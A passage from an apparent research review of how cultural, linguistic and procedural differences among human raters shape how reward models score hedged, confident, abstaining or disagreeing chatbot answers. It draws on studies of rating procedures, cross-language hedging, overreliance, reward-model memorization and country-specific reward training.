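This gives the procedural view some support. A quality check that most readers would consider routine changed nearly a fifth of the labels, and a developer could not have produced the same change by recruiting from a different group. But removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. The 13-point difference may also partly reflect the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The ratings concerned harm, where there is often no fact to check. Ghafouri and colleagues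 also leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

### Raters, scales and countries in one experiment

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied both the raters and the procedure. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person read five answers and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each was toxic, helpful, sensitive, emotionally aware or stereotypically biased. Americans worked in English and Germans in German.

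The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on different versions of the ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new answers for toxicity. Training on all the toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242. The table shows how much difference each choice made.

| Change to the training data | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
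| Five-point ratings instead of agree/disagree | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's view | 0.084 |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

How the developer handled disagreement mattered more than whether the raters were men or women. The result for keeping only unanimous ratings needs some care, because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers and this method discarded most of the data. Data loss is a less convincing explanation for the result of majority voting. Averaging also left a single rating for each answer, but it lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping all the ratings. Majority voting lowered it by only 0.158, probably because it erases the minority's view. Majority voting can also make a 53% preference for a confident wrong answer look unanimous.

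The result for scales is less relevant to how people rate, because nobody used a two-point or three-point form. Ali and colleagues made those versions by merging categories of the five-point ratings, so the experiment measured the harm from discarding information. Simple comparisons share this disadvantage because they discard the strength of a preference. Developers who record that strength may train a better model, but they give extreme responders more influence again.

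Ali and colleagues didn't train separate models on the American and German ratings, but in an extended version of their paper (2025) they report how the two countries' ratings differed after accounting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. An odds ratio below 1 means Germans were less likely than Americans to agree with the description.

| Description of the answer | Odds ratio, Germany compared with the United States | p-value |
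|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.86 | 0.073 |
| Stereotypically biased | 0.89 | 0.119 |
| Toxic | 0.93 | 0.325 |
| Sensitive | 0.98 | 0.766 |
| Emotionally aware | 1.08 | 0.333 |

None of the differences by country was statistically significant. By comparison, Black participants had 58% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for sensitivity, and men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity. In this experiment, a rater's country was less predictive of their ratings than some other characteristics were.

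A small effect of country remains possible. The p-value for helpfulness implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.73 to 1.01, so Germans' odds of calling an answer helpful could be about a quarter lower. Germans also agreed slightly less with four of the five descriptions, whether praise or criticism. A weaker tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would produce that pattern, but with differences this small it could easily be chance.

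Ali and colleagues would also have missed some differences in response style, because they merged "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", before comparing the countries. If Americans had chosen the ends of the scale more often than Germans, the merged ratings would not have shown it.

Germany and the United States are rich Western countries, and Ali and colleagues call for research in a wider range of cultures. A null result for these two is weak evidence about India and Japan, which differ far more in their use of rating scales. The participants also judged tone and bias, so the experiment can't show whether Germans and Americans differ in their tolerance for confident wrong answers.

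### What a better procedure could fix

Procedures could help raters catch more errors, and the first section's invented numbers illustrate the possible effect. In the averse pool, where an answer loses 0.4 points for hedging and gains two for being correct, the confident wrong answer wins 53% of comparisons when 15% of raters notice the error. Suppose the developer pays separate fact-checkers, who catch half of the wrong answers, and rejects every answer they catch. If raters do equally well on the rest, the wrong answer wins only about 27% of the time overall.

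However, the confident wrong answer still wins 53% of the time when checkers miss the error. The reward model then learns to punish the errors that checkers find and to reward confidence when they miss the error. Checking helps most if the checkers are good at spotting subtle mistakes, but Hosking and colleagues' raters showed that this is difficult to achieve by instruction alone.

Separating fact-checking from rating might help. In the same study, raters reported more errors in cautious answers even though those answers contained fewer. A checker who sees only the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't be swayed by the tone of the sentence around it. A second person could then judge how clear and useful the full answer is, and the developer could use that judgement only to choose between answers with the same label for correctness. Datta and Baitalik's AI judge, which was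 given the correct answers, worked in much the same way, and wording hardly ever outweighed correctness in its verdicts.

The procedure could also let raters say that they can't tell which answer is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey results change dramatically when people may answer "I don't know". In the averse pool, if half of the raters who missed the error took that option, the wrong answer's share would fall from 53% to 49%, enough to change which answer wins. The option would help less with subtle errors, because raters who miss one may feel quite sure that the answer is correct.

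All these remedies increase the influence of correctness, but they don't reduce raters' dislike of hedges. When two answers are both right, a rater who dislikes hedges will still choose the unhedged one, and the reward model will still learn to score hedged answers lower. A chat model trained on those rewards may also stop hedging on questions it is likely to get wrong.

More raters wouldn't help either. If a hedge lowers an answer's score by 0.4 points, about 60% of raters will choose the unhedged version of a correct answer over the hedged one. With 100 raters, the result might fall anywhere between 50% and 70%. With 10,000, it would be very close to 60%, but the developer would only have measured the bias more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If working conditions push raters' judgements in different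 directions, the effects tend to average out, but a push that is mostly in one direction ends up in the reward. They propose tests of this idea but have not yet collected data. The same reasoning applies to a shared dislike of doubt.

Common quality checks would miss such a dislike of hedging. Many developers look for raters who agree with their colleagues, but people with the same bias agree with each other. Consistency checks have a similar weakness, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every such check, even if the developer meant something else. Someone who always prefers "It's Canberra" to "I think it's Canberra" will pass too. Screening might make the problem worse by removing the raters who are sometimes lenient toward hedged answers.

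A developer who measures raters' dislike of hedging can also correct for it. Showing raters pairs of correct answers, one plain and one hedged, gives an estimate of its size, h, which the developer can then add to the reward of every hedged answer. Zhou, Resck and colleagues apply the same principle when they subtract each language's average, and Fein and colleagues showed that a related correction inside the reward model can nearly eliminate its penalty for hedging.

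But the right size for the correction depends on the raters. Suppose a developer hires both of the invented pools, trains a separate reward model on each, and adds 0.25 points to hedged answers in both, the average of the averse pool's 0.4 and the easygoing pool's 0.1. In the averse pool's model, the confident wrong answer would still win when fewer than about 8% of raters noticed the error, compared with 23% before the correction. The easygoing pool's model would now have the opposite fault, preferring a hedged wrong answer to a plain right one when fewer than about 10% noticed the error. To avoid both faults, the developer would have to measure the dislike of hedges separately in each pool, using hedges that sound natural in the language its raters read.

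## Whether hedges are read and rewarded differently across languages

A developer could skip that measurement if a hedge lowered an answer's score by the same amount in every language. The three views predict different results. If culture shapes the reward, raters who are used to hedges should penalize them less. If raters everywhere mark down hedged answers, the penalty should be about the same in Tokyo and Chicago. If the procedure matters most, any gap should shrink once raters do the same task with wording that sounds natural in their own language.

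There is some evidence, mainly from Japanese, that people read hedges differently in different languages. No one appears to have tested whether human raters also reward them differently.

### How often people hedge

Linguists often describe hedging as the default in Japanese. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) summarises earlier research finding that English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions, such as "I'm pretty sure" or "I believe". Japanese speakers tend to use weaker ones, such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners. *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse* (Lauwereyns, 2000) examines Japanese hedges including *kana* ("I wonder"), *tabun* ("probably") and *toka* ("or something").

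Grammar and politeness may both affect how often speakers hedge. Filipović, Brown and Engelhardt, in *Evidentiality in L2 learners and native speakers of Japanese and English*, cite research in which Japanese speakers marked second-hand news as hearsay about twice as often as English speakers did. An English speaker can say "I heard" once without repeating it. In Japanese, the verb comes at the end of the sentence, so listeners learn late that something is hearsay, and speakers repeat the marker. Indirectness is also polite in both languages, perhaps more so in Japanese. But Filipović and her co-authors warn against the stereotype, because in some situations Americans are very indirect and Japanese people are very direct.

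The pattern can reverse in formal writing. In *Use of Hedges in English and Japanese*, Fujimura-Wilson counted hedges in 30 research articles on subjects such as education, economics and linguistics. Native English writers used 25.8 per 1,000 words, Japanese writers working in English used 17.6, and Japanese writers working in Japanese used 8.7. Japanese academic style favours explicit statements, and guides tell authors to limit words like "about" and "seem".

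German and Mandarin are also hard to compare. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites a comparison of applied linguistics articles that found more hedging in German than in Chinese. A chatbot's reply to a factual question is partly conversation and partly reference work, so it's unclear which genre's hedging norms a rater would apply.

People also hedge differently in a second language. *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* found that people using English as a shared foreign language hedged more often than native speakers of English or Mandarin, but with less variety. The Japanese authors in Fujimura-Wilson's study, however, hedged less in English than native writers did.

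### Why a common hedge should matter less

The frequency of hedges matters because a rater who can't check an answer has to use the hedge to judge whether the answer is right. A hedge is evidence that an answer is wrong only if wrong answers contain hedges more often than right ones do. Suppose 70% of answers are right in each of two invented languages.

| | Hedges are rare | Hedges are common |
|---|---|---|
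| Right answers that contain a hedge | 10% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that contain a hedge | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 37% | 67% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is right | 78% | 82% |

A hedge lowers the chance that an answer is right by 41 percentage points in the first language and by 15 in the second. A sensible rater would therefore penalize hedges less in the second language, even if raters in both wanted equally reliable answers. The difference in h, the points an answer loses for a hedge, would be real, but it would come from how people talk rather than how much they value certainty.

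It would also depend on raters judging a chatbot as they would a person. If a model hedged its Japanese answers only when it was likely to be wrong, a rater who dismissed the hedges would miss a useful warning.

### How sure a word sounds

An older study of accountants shows how to separate the effect of a language from the effect of its readers. Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked American and German-speaking accountants what probability they attached to terms in international accounting standards, such as "probable" and "remote". The Americans and some of the German speakers read the terms in English, while the other German speakers read the official German translations.

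When both nationalities read the same English words, their average probability estimates differed on nine of 16 terms. The German speakers gave the lower estimate on seven of the nine. Translation can't explain the difference. Doupnik and Richter attribute it to "language-culture", a mixture of the two, but it could also reflect the difficulty of reading in a second language, which only the German speakers were doing.

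German speakers also tended to read the German translations as more extreme than the English terms. Among the 31 accountants who gave usable answers in both languages, Doupnik and Richter found significant differences on eight pairs of terms, and the German term was further from the middle in all eight. This effect of translation sometimes cancelled out the difference between Americans and German speakers reading the same English term. Americans took "virtually certain" to mean 91.75%, while German speakers took it to mean 86.24% in English and 91.87% in German translation. A study that compared only Americans reading English with German speakers reading German would have found almost no difference.

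The language-culture effect was more widespread than the translation effect. This suggests that a German rater working in English may see more doubt in an English hedge than an American rater does. But accountants treat these words as technical terms, and the gap for "virtually certain" was only about five points.

Other research finds more agreement. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies of 52 probability expressions, in which different populations broadly agreed on what most of them meant, with the notable exception of "possible".

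Filipović and her co-authors also found little difference between Japanese and English in an experiment with 76 people who spoke one or both of the languages. Participants read 14 short statements, supposedly from witness interviews, and rated the speaker's certainty from 1 to 5. Half the statements contained a hedge such as "seemed" or "apparently", or a Japanese verb ending with a similar meaning. Participants rated the plain statements well above the midpoint and the hedged ones slightly below it. The drop did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.22).

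Each group had only 13 to 26 people, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. In every group, though, 22% to 32% of the ratings for hedged statements were a 4 or a 5. Some readers of both English and Japanese evidently don't take "seemed" as a sign of doubt, perhaps because they read it as politeness.

### What models write in five languages

Rathi and colleagues' study comes closest to a rater's situation because it tested phrases that chat models had produced. The researchers gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They asked the models to express certainty or doubt in their answers. Each prompt contained five confident and five uncertain examples, with wording that crowdworkers had supplied in that language. Three other crowdworkers per language then classified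 the phrases in GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong.

The models largely followed the norms that linguists describe. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used were weak, compared with only 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

These shares are less comparable than they look. GPT-4o often answered without the requested kind of phrase, and the researchers excluded those answers. It included such a phrase in only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin ones, compared with 89% in French. Annotators also classed equivalent phrases differently across languages. They put "It is likely" in the moderate class in English but its closest German equivalent in the weak class, and they classed "I think" as weak in Japanese but moderate in French and German. Some of the difference in hedging may therefore come from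 how annotators classified the phrases.

In every language, some strongly worded answers were wrong. The table combines GPT-4o's errors with the results of the reliance experiment described below.

| Language | GPT-4o's error rate on the questions overall | Share of strongly worded answers that were wrong | How often people relied on strengtheners | Reliance × share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 66% | 7% |
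| French | 24% | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | Not tested | – |

GPT-4o's confident wrong answers were more common outside English partly because it made more errors in other languages. It also used strong wording less selectively in Mandarin, and a model that sounds sure in 80% of its answers will sound sure in many of its wrong ones.

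For the smaller Llama model, strong wording was a nearly useless guide to whether an answer was correct. In German, 77% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, the same as its overall error rate, so a rater who trusted them would have been misled most of the time.

### What bilingual readers relied on

For the reliance experiment, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. All of them also knew English, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported less than advanced proficiency. Participants did the same task that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had used with Americans. They read the opening words of an AI's reply and decided whether to use it or look the answer up. All the questions were about geography, such as the capital of Kiribati.

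Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the languages in random order. The questions came from the same set of 60, which the researchers had machine-translated. In each language, the openings were five strong phrases, five weak ones, 15 moderate ones and five plain statements.

People relied on strengtheners most often in Japanese (79%) and least often in French (55%), with English at 66% and German at 62%. The English figure is an average over all three groups, however, so subtracting it from the others mixes differences between languages with differences between people. Comparing each group with itself gives a different picture:

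- Japanese bilinguals relied more on weak, moderate and strong phrases in Japanese than in English.
- German bilinguals relied less on strengtheners in German than in English, and about equally on weak and moderate phrases.
- French bilinguals treated all three kinds of phrase roughly alike in the two languages.

French therefore doesn't seem to make people distrust strengtheners, even though it has the lowest figure. If the French group also relied on English strengtheners about 55% of the time, the other two groups must have averaged about 72% in English to bring the overall figure to 66%. The French group would then be about 17 points below the others on the same English phrases. That gap could reflect national culture or simply who signed up.

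The Japanese result is the strongest sign that languages differ. Participants were significantly more likely to rely on an answer despite a hedge in Japanese than in English. One would expect this if hedges are so common in Japanese that they reveal little. The result is also compatible with those of Filipović and her co-authors, since a reader may recognise that a speaker sounds unsure and still decide that the answer is good enough to use.

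But participants also relied more on answers with strengtheners in Japanese, and reading hedges as weaker would not explain that. Something else about the Japanese version may have made participants trust the AI more or made them less inclined to look things up.

The last column of the table shows what Rathi and colleagues call the overreliance risk, which is reliance multiplied by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. A model that hedges more in Japanese is therefore not necessarily safer for Japanese readers. The calculation assumes that people would rely on answers to exam questions as often as they did on answers about geography.

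A reward model depends more on the gap between plain and hedged answers than on how much people rely on either one alone. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied slightly less on plain statements in French and German than in English, but about the same amount on weak phrases. In Japanese, they relied more on weak phrases than in English. The advantage of a plain answer over a hedged one may therefore be larger in English than in the other three languages. If preferences follow the same pattern, a reward model trained on English comparisons would penalize hedging more than one trained on comparisons in those languages. The paper does not test this gap directly.

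### What the bilingual design leaves untested

Testing bilinguals in both languages separates the effect of language from differences between people, because many of a person's traits stay the same in both. Trust in AI, a dislike of looking things up, or knowledge of the capitals of Pacific islands will affect how often someone relies on answers in either language, so these traits cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Comparing Japanese people in Osaka with Americans in Ohio would mix the effects of these traits with the effect of the wording.

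The same subtraction removes much of what people usually mean by culture. If growing up in Japan makes people tolerant of doubt in any language, a Japanese bilingual would be lenient towards hedges in both halves of the experiment, and the comparison would show no difference. The design can detect only habits that change with the language, and some of those may also be cultural, since people may adopt different manners when they switch languages.

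Rathi and colleagues also don't report participants' first languages or where they lived. If many in the Japanese group were native English speakers, they may have missed the force of some Japanese hedges, which would reflect how learners read Japanese rather than Japanese norms. Filipović and her co-authors cite evidence that first- and second-language speakers of English draw different conclusions about a witness's certainty from the same modal verbs.

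The French, German and Japanese figures for strengtheners are also imprecise, because each is based on only about 225 choices, from 45 people responding to five phrases each. Machine translation may have made some questions sound odd, which could affect how competent the AI seemed. There are no reliance figures for Mandarin, the language in which GPT-4o sounded most certain, because the models produced too few weak phrases for a fair test.

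The error rates are probably out of date, because newer models than those tested may use strengtheners in different proportions and make fewer mistakes. How people read "I think" in Japanese is less likely to have changed in two years.

The most serious limit for reward models is that whether people rely on an answer doesn't show whether they prefer it. Someone who sees "It might be" and decides to look up the capital of Malawi has responded sensibly to a warning, but they may either rate the answer highly because they are grateful for the warning or find it useless and pick a rival that sounds sure. Participants also saw only one opening at a time, with no city named and no second answer to choose. Datta and Baitalik tested preferences across four languages and found almost no difference, but their judge was an AI model.

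### Abstention and disagreement by country

No published study appears to have asked people in several countries to rate a chatbot that says "I don't know". The closest evidence is Karlsson and Allwood's finding that Swedes more readily say nobody can answer a question.

People's general statements that they value truth don't show how they would rate a hedged answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) notes that direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI remain scarce. It analysed how PRISM participants said an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested, at 49%, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. A person who wants sources might welcome an admission that there aren't any, while one who wants an expert might see the same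 reply as a failure.

The closest human evidence on disagreeing with a user concerns criticism between friends. Zhu (2023), in *Cross-cultural differences in giving critical feedback*, asked 200 people in the United States and 184 in China to think of a friend's shortcoming they had never raised with that friend, then rate how willing they would be to mention it, from 1 to 8. Chinese participants averaged 4.65 and Americans 4.28, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

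The Chinese participants also expected criticism to do more good and hurt the friend less, though both groups expected about the same damage to the friendship. These results count against the assumption that people in a collectivist country would rather avoid an awkward truth.

These results are weak evidence about raters, however. The Chinese sample was 75% women and the American one 42%, and the participants were recruited through different sites. Both averages were near the middle of the scale, and the Chinese ratings were less spread out, so a tendency among Chinese participants to avoid the ends of the scale could explain part of the gap. Above all, Zhu studied people's willingness to criticise others, and someone can be frank with friends yet still resent a chatbot that corrects them. No published study appears to have compared how raters in different countries score such corrections.

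Asking a chat model to play the raters would not fill this gap. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about personal conflicts to eight models, in 12 languages besides English. The models either read and answered the question in the language itself or answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language. They chose confrontation more often when playing native speakers in English. In one example, GPT-5.5 recommended a less direct approach when it wrote in Korean, but confrontation when it played a Korean speaker in English. A researcher could make Koreans look more or less comfortable with disagreement by changing the prompt. Won and Hu stress that neither set of answers is evidence about real communities.

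### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the rater's country, the language of the task, whether each answer is right, and whether it is plain, hedged or an abstention. All raters would get the same instructions, pay, time and access to a search engine.

Existing data can't replace this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses 29,347 PRISM ratings, and somebody could code the same answers for hedges. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that PRISM includes only nine people from Japan, nine from India and one from Brazil. Community Alignment has far more people per country, but it has none in Japan and was not built around questions with right answers.

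Country and language can't be fully crossed, because few Americans read Japanese well. The accountants' study gets around this with three groups: Americans working in English, Japanese people working in English, and Japanese people working in Japanese. Comparing the two groups working in English would show the effect of the reader, including any difficulty with a second language, while comparing the two Japanese groups would show the effect of the language. Doupnik and Richter also planned to vary nationality within a single language by comparing Germans with Austrians and Swiss who read the same German questionnaire.

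Four kinds of pairwise comparison would cover most of what the reward depends on.

| Answers to compare | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" | The penalty for a hedge (h) |
| "It's Sydney" and "I think it's Canberra" | Tolerance for confident wrong answers |
| "It's Sydney" and "I don't know" | Whether raters prefer a guess to an abstention |
| To a user who has said Sydney: "Yes, Sydney" and "No, it's Canberra" | Whether raters accept disagreement with the user |

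Actual questions would have to be harder than this one, or nearly every rater would notice the error. The researchers could also ask raters afterwards which answer was wrong, to estimate d, the share who notice, and help separate a dislike of hedges from a lack of knowledge.

Writing the hedges would take the most care. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, resources that link expressions of uncertainty to levels of confidence are scarce in English and practically non-existent in other languages. It would be better to test two sets of hedges than one. For the first, native speakers could choose phrases that sound equally unsure in Japanese and English. The second would contain the hedges that chat models produce most often in each language, because a Japanese chatbot's usual hedge may be milder than an English chatbot's, and testing only matched phrases might remove that part of the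 effect.

The number of raters depends on the smallest difference worth finding. In the first section's example, the confident wrong answer won 53% of comparisons in the averse pool and 47% in the easygoing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent choices:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

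For 53% and 47%, n is about 1,090 choices per group if the choices are independent. But one person's choices are not independent, because somebody who dislikes hedges will tend to reject them repeatedly. If each rater makes m choices and any two choices by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many choices. With 20 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 3,160 choices, or roughly 160 raters.

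The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. At 0.3, the requirement rises from 160 to about 365 raters per group. Longer sessions wouldn't help much, since even 100 choices from each rater would only reduce the 160 to about 120. The questions are a sample too, so it would be unwise to use the same 20 for everyone.

Testing the same bilinguals in both languages would require far fewer people. If each person's general attitude to hedges is the same in both languages, it cancels out of the comparison, and about 50 people making 20 choices in each language would be enough to detect the six-point difference. Comparing countries still requires the larger groups.

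Three groups of 160 come to 480 people, a number researchers could easily recruit. YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries for Zhang and colleagues. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany each make 11 choices between pairs of AI systems with different traits, in the main language of their country. Detecting smaller differences would take more raters. Researchers would need about 630 in each group to tell 52% from 55%, a gap that could change which answer wins when few raters notice the error.

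## Whether reward models learn the habits of the group that trained them

Even if that experiment found a difference between countries, it would affect chat models only if reward models learned it. A reward model is trained on conversations, answers and raters' choices, without the raters' nationalities. The reward models described below correctly predict which answer a new person will prefer about 60–70% of the time, so they could easily miss a small difference between countries.

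Reward models pick up some traits of the people whose ratings they are trained on, as Ali and colleagues' models trained on women's and men's ratings suggested. But the clearest example in a reward model concerns how raters were recruited, not where they live. Training on one country's ratings can also make a reward model better at predicting that country's choices, although much of the improvement may be unrelated to the country.

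### Measuring what a reward model memorizes

Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much reward models depend on having seen a particular person's choices. They used a quantity called counterfactual memorization, which they calculated for each pair of answers:

memorization = (probability given to the rater's choice by models trained on the pair) − (probability given to it by models not trained on the pair)

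Suppose models trained on a pair give the rater's actual choice a 95% chance, and models not trained on it give that choice 60%. The memorization score is the difference, 0.35. A choice that fits the general pattern scores near zero, because a model can predict it from other people's choices. A high score means the choice was hard to predict from the rest of the data.

The researchers trained 25 copies of a small reward model on PRISM and another 25 on the English part of Community Alignment, which covers about 770 people in India and the United States. Each person's choices were in the training data for 20 copies and not for the other five. Keeping all of a person's choices together stopped a model from learning someone's tastes from one conversation and using them to predict that person's choices in another.

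They then used software and AI models to label the answers for features such as length, politeness, hedging and refusal. A second model learned to predict memorization from these features and the datasets' information about each user. The table shows how much each group of features changed that model's predictions on average.

| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat model wrote the answer | 0.45 | Same model throughout |
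| How strongly people preferred the chosen answer | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal, hedging and similar behaviour | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.01 |

User traits mattered modestly in PRISM but ranked second in Community Alignment. These are associations, and the features explained only about a third of the variation in memorization in Community Alignment and two-fifths in PRISM. The researchers deliberately trained past the point of best accuracy, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorization. A partial repeat on PRISM with a model three times as large led to the same conclusions.

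### The users who stood out

Most of the effect of user traits in Community Alignment came from people with no more than a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices much worse when the training data left this group out. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The group did differ in recruitment, since nearly all of them joined in a second wave that Meta's researchers had added to include more people with less education.

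The reward models had no information about education or recruitment, so they must have learned the difference from the users' prompts and choices. The difference could reflect different tastes, but the second wave might also have had different instructions or chosen less carefully. A developer who recruits Indian raters in one wave and American raters in another could easily mistake such a difference for a cultural one.

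Country made little difference in the same data. Living in India lowered predicted memorization by 0.19 on the study's scale, and living in the United States lowered it by 0.17. Everyone in this part of the dataset lived in one of those two countries, so the relevant figure is the gap between them, about 0.02. By comparison, having at most a secondary education raised predicted memorization by 0.34.

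That doesn't show that Indians and Americans have the same tastes. If Indian raters all disliked hedges equally, a reward model that could recognise Indian users from their prompts could learn the habit from some of them and apply it to the rest, without having to memorize anything about each individual. This measure is therefore most likely to miss habits that everyone in a country shares.

Differences between regions are slightly larger in PRISM. Memorization was higher for people in western Asia (by 0.11) and sub-Saharan Africa (by 0.08), while living in North America or northern Europe made almost no difference. Most of PRISM's data comes from these last two regions, so the models had fewer people from whom to learn the tastes of other regions. The estimates for western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa are each based on at most about 5% of the pairs.

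A rater's response style can also affect what a model memorizes. The PRISM models were trained to score two answers further apart when the user had done so, and they memorized these pairs most. This would give raters who give extreme scores more influence, but the effect was mostly limited to the training data. A wide gap between a user's scores improved predictions of unseen choices only about a third as much as it improved predictions of choices in the training data.

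### Hedges, refusals and agreement

The same study suggests whether the reward models learned to favour or penalise hedges. A model that has learned to penalise hedging in general will tend to predict the wrong choice when an unfamiliar user chooses a hedged answer over an unhedged one. The table shows how much each feature changed the models' success on unseen pairs when only the chosen answer had it. A positive number suggests that the models favoured the feature, and a negative number suggests that they penalised it.

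| Feature of the chosen answer | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Partly complies with the request | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Fully complies with the request | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Contains a disclaimer | −0.21 | Too rare to judge |
| Refuses | −0.12 | Too rare to judge |
| Contains a hedge | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Adopts the user's framing without question | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| Validates the user | +0.09 | 0.00 |

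The models learned a strong general preference for answers that do what the user asks. When a rater preferred a disclaimer, the PRISM models had to memorize that choice as an exception. Reward models might also learn to prefer "I don't know" only as an exception if they treat it as a failure to comply, though the features don't distinguish admissions of ignorance from safety refusals.

Hedging had almost no effect on the models' preferences in PRISM. In Community Alignment, the models slightly preferred answers that didn't hedge, and this preference was a little over half as strong as their preference for compliance. Only one of the two answers hedged in more than a quarter of the pairs in each dataset, so the small effects can't be explained by hedging being rare.

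These effects look surprisingly small beside the hedge penalties that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models. However, they put a hedge before the whole answer to a factual question, whereas many hedges in ordinary conversations concern only a detail or an opinion. The larger penalty is probably a better guide to how reward models treat answers like "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra".

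The results on sycophancy are mixed, and the sycophancy features explained little overall. In both datasets, the models tended to give lower scores to answers that adopted the user's framing without question, but the PRISM models tended to give higher scores to answers that validated the user.

Verhoeven and colleagues don't report whether the effect of a hedge differed between Indian and American users. They plan to release their labels, so somebody could check this without recruiting new raters. That would be a useful first test, although the labels don't record which answers were correct.

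### Training on one country's ratings

A more direct approach is to train a separate reward model for each country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues did this for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They further trained two existing reward models, OpenAssistant's and the newer and larger Tülu 3, on each country's PRISM ratings. They then tested how often each model predicted the choices of other people from the same country.

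The researchers also tried two ways of concentrating on what was distinctive about each country. Filtering removes pairs on which the original "global" model already agrees with the rater. Weighting reduces the influence of a pair when the global model strongly disagrees with the rater, on the assumption that such choices are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. In the basic version, the weight is

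weight = e^(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), up to a maximum of 1

where r is the global model's score. If the global model puts the rejected answer one point ahead, the pair counts 37% as much as usual.

| Further training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's ratings | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtered and weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

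The older model improved by almost five percentage points at best, and the newer one by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues seem to have chosen the tuned settings using the same test data, which would inflate the 63.4% figure. Results also varied by country. With ordinary training on all the ratings, the OpenAssistant model's accuracy rose from 52% to 61% for Mexico but fell from 64% to 62% for South Africa.

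The average gain is the net result of many changes in both directions. Before the extra training, the OpenAssistant model disagreed with the raters on about 41% of pairs. Ordinary training corrected about 27% of these disagreements, which added some 11 points to the model's accuracy, but the model also lost about 8 points on pairs it had previously got right. Training on a country's ratings apparently disrupted a good deal of what the model had already learned about people's preferences.

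Some of the gain may come from learning about PRISM rather than about the country. PRISM's answers are short and come from 21 chat models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that memorization in PRISM depended most on which model wrote the answer. A reward model trained on Chilean ratings could improve by learning which of those chat models most people like, and it might learn the same thing from Mexican or Canadian ratings. Oh and colleagues do not report how a model trained on one country's ratings performs on another's, the comparison needed to isolate the effect of country.

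Their test on survey opinions has the same weakness. They compared the reward models' scores for possible survey answers with how people in each country answered. Similarity rose from around 83 to 92 out of 100 for Canada, Chile and Mexico, but did not improve for Australia. The three gains are so similar that they could come from something all the training had in common. The gains also come from a selected group of countries, because the researchers ran this test only where their method had worked best on PRISM.

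A student project at Stanford compared models across countries and found little sign of a national effect. The students trained four versions of a chat model, one each for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They trained each version directly on about 600 PRISM pairs from its country, using only conversations about neutral topics. None of the versions reliably matched the opinions of its own country better than those of the others, and the Chilean and Mexican versions matched their own countries slightly less well.

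The students also compared the style of the American and British versions on 22 measures, including hedging. Only three differed reliably: the number of colons, the number of question marks and the variety of vocabulary. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 22 tests. A classifier trained on the measures identified the correct version 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

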